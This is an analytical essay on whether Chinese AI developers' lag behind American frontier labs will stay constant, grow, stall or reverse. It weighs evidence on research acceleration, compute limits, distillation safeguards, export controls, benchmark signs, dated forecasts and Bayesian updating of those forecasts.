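There are reasons to be cautious about the factor of two. METR gets only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and that figure is more relevant to China's lag behind the frontier as a whole. Epoch AI's public scores show almost no recent change in the rate of progress. The best American score rose by 14.8 points a year between September 2024 and August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from then to June 2026.

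Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, could explain the public models. He argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. Outsiders can't test those models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

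The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had a very similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused it. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 could be the same one-off change, a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and credited reasoning models, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, Anthropic would now be growing quickly but wouldn't necessarily keep speeding up.

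Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, suggests another explanation, that Anthropic expanded its research compute along with its AI labour. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has good reason to buy more compute to test them. When Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Both his argument and Cotra's rest on assumptions about Anthropic, whose research budget outsiders can't see. But his explanation is plausible, and it matters for whether a company short of chips could accelerate in the same way.

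By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, described no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed its new model's unusually good results to more compute and organisational investment. At the end of November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview covered by The News International that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

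The two accounts may differ because things really changed over a few weeks, or because Kavukcuoglu used the term loosely for AI that helps with programming. Google's report is based on the company's own measurements of progress, so it deserves more weight than an interview. It also suggests that a company can automate most of its coding without obviously developing models faster.

Coding and well-defined experiments are also the easiest parts of research to automate, since a computer can check much of the work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People also did better than the models at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing what to research still requires people, their pace will limit how much the loop speeds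 up.

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but the evidence leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. It is not yet clear that the frontier as a whole has sped up again since reasoning models arrived.

### Would the leader pull away?

The formula shows what acceleration would do to the delay. If the leader's pace doubles, it gains in one year what used to take two, so its effective compute grows 144-fold a year instead of 12-fold. Starting again from a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute, the results depend heavily on how the follower responds:

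| Leader's growth per year | Follower's growth per year | Delay for the leader's level after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-fold | 12-fold | 11 months | 11 months |
| 12-fold | 8-fold | 16 months | 18 months |
| 144-fold | 12-fold | 23 months | 35 months |
| 144-fold | 42-fold | 11 months | 15 months |
| 144-fold | 12-fold, then 144-fold once it reaches the level where the leader sped up | 11 months | 11 months |
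| 144-fold | 144-fold | 6 months | 6 months |

If the leader's effective compute grows 144-fold a year and the follower's still grows 12-fold, the delay grows by a year every year. This is roughly what people mean when they say that the United States will pull away. But the follower's arrival date doesn't change. If AGI requires 144 times the leader's present effective compute and both grow 12-fold a year, the leader reaches it in two years and the follower 11 months later. If only the leader speeds up to 144-fold, it arrives in one year, while the follower still arrives in two years and 11 months. The delay grows from 11 months to 23 only because the leader arrives earlier.

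If the follower speeds up later than the leader, the gap in ability can become enormous while the delay stays the same. Eleven months after the leader doubles its pace, the follower reaches the level at which the leader did so. By then the leader has 100 times as much effective compute as the follower, up from ten times. But the follower now doubles its pace too, so it stays 11 months behind. This holds for any feedback loop, however explosive, if the speed of progress depends only on how capable a company's AI already is.

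Recursive self-improvement makes the delay grow only if the follower progresses more slowly than the leader did *at the same level of ability*. If a Chinese company did progress more slowly, the likely reason would be that it had fewer or worse chips.

**Experiments need compute.** This is usually a reply to the claim that the leader will pull away, because a million AI researchers are of little use if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. It does limit how fast the leader can accelerate. But it limits a Chinese company more. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

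speed of progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A lab with as much human talent as the leader but a tenth of its research compute would progress 35% as fast. If AI does the research, the number of researchers also depends on chips. A lab with a tenth of the leader's chips, both for experiments and for running AI researchers, would then progress only 10% as fast. China now has plenty of good human researchers, but automation would leave it short of researchers as well as chips.

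These percentages exaggerate the effect on the delay. A follower catching up to the leader's old level works on easier problems than the leader's current ones, and it often knows which solutions worked. It also reaches that level later, when it has more chips than it has today. If even the 35% had applied to all of China's progress in methods since 2023, Chinese models would have fallen much further behind than they have. Copying must have made up for much of the difference, so the future delay depends on whether the results of automated research are as easy to copy as those of human research.

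Some discoveries will leak through model outputs and staff who change jobs. Chinese companies can also use the leaders' public models as research assistants, as Anthropic says Alibaba did with Claude, and so get part of the benefit of automated research without developing the AI themselves. But a company whose research depends on unreleased models can keep more of its discoveries secret. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." It evidently believes it has discoveries worth hiding, and publishing less about them is an obvious way to extend its lead.

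Theft could shorten the delay, at least temporarily. If an American company soon builds an AI able to replace its human researchers, Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the weights. Stealing the weights would reduce the delay for that model to almost nothing. But China could run far fewer copies of the automated researcher than the American company, so it would fall behind again unless it could keep stealing.

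**Followers have reason to automate research too, and they have started.** In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI generated 80% of its newly committed code, according to Qian, and the Shanghai Innovation Institute had already automated its search for neural network designs. MiniMax avoided the term "recursive self-improvement" then, but by December it was more open about the subject. 郑 reports that recursive self-improvement was one of the fields in which MiniMax tested M4, and that the company's results placed M4 among the best Chinese and open models in most of the fields.

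None of this shows that Chinese research has sped up. Google also has AI write most of its code, and it measured no significant acceleration. The Shanghai institute's count of new designs is weak evidence of their value, because a design that works well in a small model often loses its advantage in a large one, and testing it in a large one takes a lot of compute. Nobody has published an assessment of a Chinese company comparable to METR's assessment of Anthropic. The Chinese examples make it unlikely that automation will remain an American monopoly, but they don't show how much it helps companies with far fewer chips.

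Chinese companies will probably speed up when their models become as good at research as Anthropic's were in late 2025, though by less than Anthropic did. In that case, the closest match is the fourth row of the table, where the follower gets half the leader's speed-up and the delay grows from 11 months to 15 over two years. If the leader's speed-up is smaller than METR thinks, or comes mostly from a one-off change that Chinese companies have already copied, the delay may not grow.

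### What decides whether China arrives

Most of these factors affect only when China reaches AGI. Starting with a smaller share of effective compute would delay China, but even if it started with a thousandth of the leader's compute, the delay would be under three years as long as both grew 12-fold a year. Stronger safeguards against distillation would slow China down without stopping its own research. AI self-improvement in the United States would widen the gap mainly by bringing the American date forward, and it could bring China's date forward too if the discoveries leak. It would keep China from AGI only if the United States used its more capable AI to block China's progress.

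China would fail to reach AGI only if its progress slowed almost to zero for many years, or if it hit a limit below AGI that the leader could overcome with its larger stock of chips. The second possibility is harder to rule out, because nobody knows how much compute AGI needs or how far better methods can reduce that amount. But if an American company reached AGI, Chinese companies would then know that it was possible and roughly how much compute it had taken.

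## What evidence would tell the possible paths apart

Chinese models would keep improving and stay behind American ones whether the lag is constant or growing, so most news fits either path. Evidence helps distinguish the paths only if it is more likely on one than on the other.

Telling these two paths apart will take time, even with good measurements. Scores on Epoch AI's index usually have a two-point margin of error, so the gap between two models is uncertain by almost three points, or about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Two measurements of the lag would have to differ by about three and a half months to show that it had changed. That would take seven months if the lag grows by half a month every month, but more than two years if it grows by six weeks a year, as scores up to July 2026 roughly suggest. Averaging over many models would shorten both times.

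### Six signs to watch

Held-out benchmarks are tests whose questions developers never see. The table gives rough predictions for them and for five other signs:

| Sign | Constant lag | Growing lag | Stall | Overtaking | Observed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag on held-out benchmarks | Stays within about 5 to 9 months | Lengthens over several releases | Lengthens by a month every month | Falls below zero and stays there | Gap up from 12 to 18 points on a mostly private index; lag in hacking roughly unchanged |
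| Time between flagship releases | About 6 months | 9 months or more, or smaller gains each time | No larger models | Shorter than for American companies | Kimi K3 in July, an improved version in October; GLM-5.5 late |
| Long tasks and paid work | Today's American scores reached by mid-2027 | Gap widens here first | Scores level off | Clients prefer Chinese models at equal prices | First place on one coding test, about half the best score on research tasks |
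| Share of training on Chinese chips | Rises | Rises, but models come later or smaller | Rises for lack of alternatives | Rises to include the world's best models | Complete training runs, but none for China's best models |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | Grows roughly as planned | Grows more slowly than foreign supply | Stays far below plan | Approaches foreign quality and volume | Enough for about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026 |
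| New methods first found in China | Some, copied by both sides | Few that matter at large scale | Mostly ways to save compute | American companies copy the main advances | Efficient designs and training methods |

Held-out benchmarks are the best single sign, if the test stays the same. Huxiu compares December's gap of 18 points with January's 4, but Artificial Analysis replaced its index in between. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the best American model on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one. The change of test therefore added 9 points to the gap, while everything afterwards added 6. Those 9 points may reflect a real weakness that the old version missed, but they don't show that China fell behind during the year.

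Artificial Analysis's Progress Index puts old and new models on one scale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used it to measure how much earlier a closed model had reached each new open-weight model's score. The lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Three releases are too few to establish a trend, but they are evidence that the lag has not grown steadily since early 2025.

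The lag in hacking seems to have changed little since the summer. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests on new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a model from June, on three of the networks, and neither model completed the hardest one. AISI thinks its July estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag still broadly holds. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have more underlying ability than these tests show, because Moonshot deliberately weakened its ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

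Long tasks are closer to the work AGI would have to do. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added a private test of simulated office projects that last several weeks and involve many linked tasks and thousands of files. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on the October index were uneven. It beat every American model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, with 67%. But it scored only 34% on scientific research tasks, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 45% on hard physics problems, compared with Astra's 72%. If the lag is constant, a Chinese model should match Astra's research score between about February and June 2027.

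The share of training done on Chinese chips is of limited use for telling the four paths apart, because Beijing's policy should raise it on all of them. A better test is whether models trained on those chips are as good as the best Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips. Memory output is much more useful for predicting the models of 2028 than those of early 2027, because factories have to make the memory before anyone can train on it. If CXMT falls far short of its planned expansion once the foreign stockpiles are gone, a stall becomes much more likely.

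A major new method from a Chinese company would be the best early sign that China is overtaking the US, since no follower can take the lead by copying alone. Continual learning, which DeepSeek's founder considers the next step towards AGI, is a good test case. If DeepSeek published a method that worked and American companies adopted it, the usual direction of learning would have reversed. This sign is hard to judge, however, because companies that keep their methods secret may have found the same method earlier.

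### Signs that fit every path

A country's position on public leaderboards can change within days. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world at its launch in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had passed GPT-6 Astra. Three days after his article, the new version of the index put the same model 11 points below Astra. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call every benchmark a product of its era in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. A rise in the rankings may only mean that Chinese companies have mastered the skills that were hard a year ago, which they would also do if their lag were constant or slowly growing.

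**Download counts** will favour Chinese companies whichever path China takes, because their models are free to download and the best American ones can't be downloaded. Downloads can also reflect attention rather than useful work. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work despite the excitement in January 2025, which is surely an exaggeration. By contrast, they think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that have made Anthropic rich. Customers' spending on such work would be better evidence than downloads, especially if they chose Chinese models that cost as much as American ones.

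Official speeches are weak evidence because they change slowly and commit Beijing to little. Beijing would call for self-reliance and technological leadership whether its companies were seven months or two years behind. Decisions that require it to give something up are better evidence. For example, if Beijing suddenly approved large imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, that would probably mean it was worried that its AI companies were falling too far behind.

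**Single model launches** show the lag at its shortest. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind on the Progress Index. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) nevertheless presents the 93 days as the time Moonshot took to catch up.

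People also judge new models before outsiders have tested them much. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly cut the American lead from months to weeks. Two days later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 was far behind the top American models in government tests of hacking ability. Weakness in hacking doesn't refute a claim about overall ability, but that claim was based on only a few days of testing.

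### The restrictions of late 2026 as a natural experiment

American companies made their models harder to distil during 2026, and on 19 November Washington restricted the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nobody designed these measures as an experiment, but they suddenly took away part of what Chinese developers had relied on. A comparison of the lag before and after isn't enough to measure the effect, since American companies may speed up at the same time. It needs developers that face the same frontier without the same restrictions:

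effect = change in the restricted developer's lag − change in the unrestricted developer's lag

Comparing Moonshot with Amazon could help separate the effect of the chip restrictions from the effect of a faster frontier. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December and can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford. Suppose, with invented numbers, that by the end of 2027 Moonshot's lag has grown from two months to six, and Amazon's from six months to eight. The faster frontier would explain Amazon's two extra months and two of Moonshot's four, and the restrictions would explain the rest.

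The comparison is imperfect because Amazon has different aims and staff, and one company is a very small control group. Chinese companies that use fewer rented chips would be more similar to Moonshot, but they learn from Moonshot's published models, so a restriction on Moonshot would affect them too. Ergo does show that plentiful chips don't guarantee a short lag, since Raschka puts it 175 days behind at release, almost three times as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

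Less computing should make Chinese models later or smaller, while less distillation could leave them on time and at full size but worse at the skills that are easiest to learn from a stronger model. scaling01 found that since about August to October 2025, the leading Chinese companies had gained points on the Artificial Analysis index faster than the American ones. Distillation is one possible reason, but Chinese companies may also have trained for the abilities that the index tests, or had a lucky year. If distillation was the reason and the safeguards against it work, this advantage in speed should disappear in 2027.

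The first models developed mostly under the computing rule will probably appear in the second half of 2027, because the rule doesn't fully apply until 17 February 2027 and large models take months to train and refine. The delay of GLM-5.5 may be partly an early effect of the distillation safeguards.

**Stockpiles** are the first of three things that could make the experiment misleading. Companies can keep using the chips and memory they already have, and Alibaba still has the millions of answers that Anthropic says it collected from Claude. So good Chinese models in early 2027 would be weak evidence that the restrictions don't matter.

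Delayed releases can make the lag look longer than it is. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after customers could first use the model, and DeepSeek's new release policy could lead to much longer delays. Analysts should therefore date each model from the day outsiders can first test it. They should also check how good a late model is, because a model that arrives three months late hasn't increased the lag if it is also three months more advanced than planned.

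**Withheld American models** have the opposite effect, making China's lag look smaller than it is. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because the rules on releasing them were unclear. He expected the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 to end talk of China catching up. Both came out in September. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index within nine weeks, but trailed GPT-6 Astra by a wide margin on the new Intelligence Index. If American companies start to withhold models for longer, the public lag could shrink while the real one grows.

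### What each path predicts for 2027

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a convenient target because it led both Artificial Analysis indexes in early December. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese developers took five to nine months to match earlier American records. If that lag stays constant, a Chinese developer should match Fable 5.2 on that index between April and August 2027. Lags on the Progress Index have been shorter, so on the same path a match should come there by about March.

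If the lag grows, the date when China matches Fable 5.2 depends heavily on how fast it grows. If China were seven months behind and progressed at half the American speed, it would need 14 months, until January 2028. If the lag grew by only six weeks a year, China would match Fable 5.2 in the same range of months as it would with a constant lag, so this test couldn't distinguish a growing lag from a constant one.

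If Chinese progress stalled, no Chinese model would match Fable 5.2 in 2027. Chinese models have been gaining about a point a month on Epoch AI's index, so if the best Chinese score rose only two or three points in the whole year, that would be a clear sign of a stall. Chinese companies would probably still release new models that were cheaper to run or better at narrow tasks.

To show that China had overtaken the United States, a Chinese model would have to take first place on an index of mostly private tests and hold it for, say, three months, even after American labs released their next models. A lead on long tasks would be especially convincing, since Chinese models have usually been weakest there.

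Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, so its next is due around January. An on-time release would be weak evidence about the computing rule's effect, because most of the work will predate the February deadline. A long delay would be more informative, but it might have other causes.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That lag would be longer than the latest estimates but well within the range of 4 to 14 months that Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025. It would be good evidence for the growing-lag path only if it lasted or kept growing.

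### Forecasts with dates

In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trends of Chinese and American scores to produce forecasts that others can check. The first three use Epoch AI's index and come with 90% ranges:

| Forecast | Central date | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model reaches the level of Claude Mythos Preview | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |
| Moonshot reaches it | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
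| Z.ai reaches it | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
| Moonshot passes Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index | February 2027 | None |
| China passes the United States on the same index | Late 2027 | None |

The first two forecasts are inconsistent. China reaches the level as soon as any Chinese company does, so the national date can't be later than Moonshot's. The forecasts conflict because scaling01 fitted separate trend lines to the country and to each company, and a line through one company's few models can be much steeper than the national line.

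The ranges are also too narrow because they are based on a score of exactly 161 for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI hadn't scored the model, so scaling01 converted a figure from Anthropic's own version of the index. The true score could be anywhere from 158 to 166. At a rate of one point a month, this uncertainty alone could bring the date forward by three months or push it back by five.

There are already signs that March was too pessimistic. The forecast used a preliminary score for Kimi K3 that was almost two points too low. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro has passed Claude Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview, and in AISI's new hacking tests it matched Mythos 5. Neither result settles the forecast, because Chinese models have been further behind on Epoch AI's index than on other indexes. If Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 161 or more on Epoch AI's index, that would settle it, and China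 would have reached that level about two months before the range began.

The forecasts of overtaking are much weaker. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01's trend lines for the two countries never cross. They cross on the Artificial Analysis index, but the testers have since replaced the version he used, so nobody can score those forecasts as he made them. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* similarly predicts that a Chinese company will take first place on a major leaderboard such as LMArena or the Artificial Analysis index, with a lead that covers broad ability and survives routine updates. The page listed Chinese models in LMArena's top five, but not in first place. On the Artificial Analysis index, the prediction looked further from coming true in December than in October.

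Chinese researchers have been cautious too. At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20%, and called that optimistic. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap might be widening. Both knew from experience how little computing power they had for research. But Lin's estimate is only about overtaking, so it is compatible with either a constant or a growing lag. Tang spoke before Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro came out, so his warning doesn't take them into account.

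### How much one result should change the odds

Bayes' rule turns a result into new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a result is on one path than on the other. Suppose a forecaster considers a constant and a growing lag equally likely and ignores the other two paths. Suppose also that no Chinese model has matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index by the end of August 2027. The forecaster had given this an 80% chance if the lag was growing and a 20% chance if it was constant, so the ratio is 4. The odds of a growing lag therefore rise from even to 4 to 1, which raises its probability from 50% to 80%. If a Chinese model had matched Fable 5.2 by then, the probability would have fallen to 20%.

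Choosing the 80% and the 20% is harder than doing the arithmetic. "Growing lag" covers both a lag that grows by six weeks a year and one that grows by half a month every month, and the two lead to different predictions. If the forecaster gives a missed deadline a 30% chance with slow growth and a 90% chance with fast growth, and considers the two equally likely, the average is 60%. The ratio then falls from 4 to 3, and the probability rises only to 75%.

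Past data is of little help in estimating these likelihoods, because Chinese developers have matched only a handful of American records since 2024, and did so under weaker restrictions than those of 2027. Washington could also relax its computing rule in a trade deal, or Beijing could let in more Nvidia chips. Either change would make a likelihood based on the present rules wrong.

The same evidence is also easy to count twice. A Chinese model that does badly on one private test will probably do badly on another for the same reason, so the second result should change the odds much less than the first. Two results that each have a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the probability from 50% to 94% only if they were independent. The widening gap in points and the disappearance of Chinese models from the top ten in December, for instance, are largely the same event, because both followed from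 the American releases in November.
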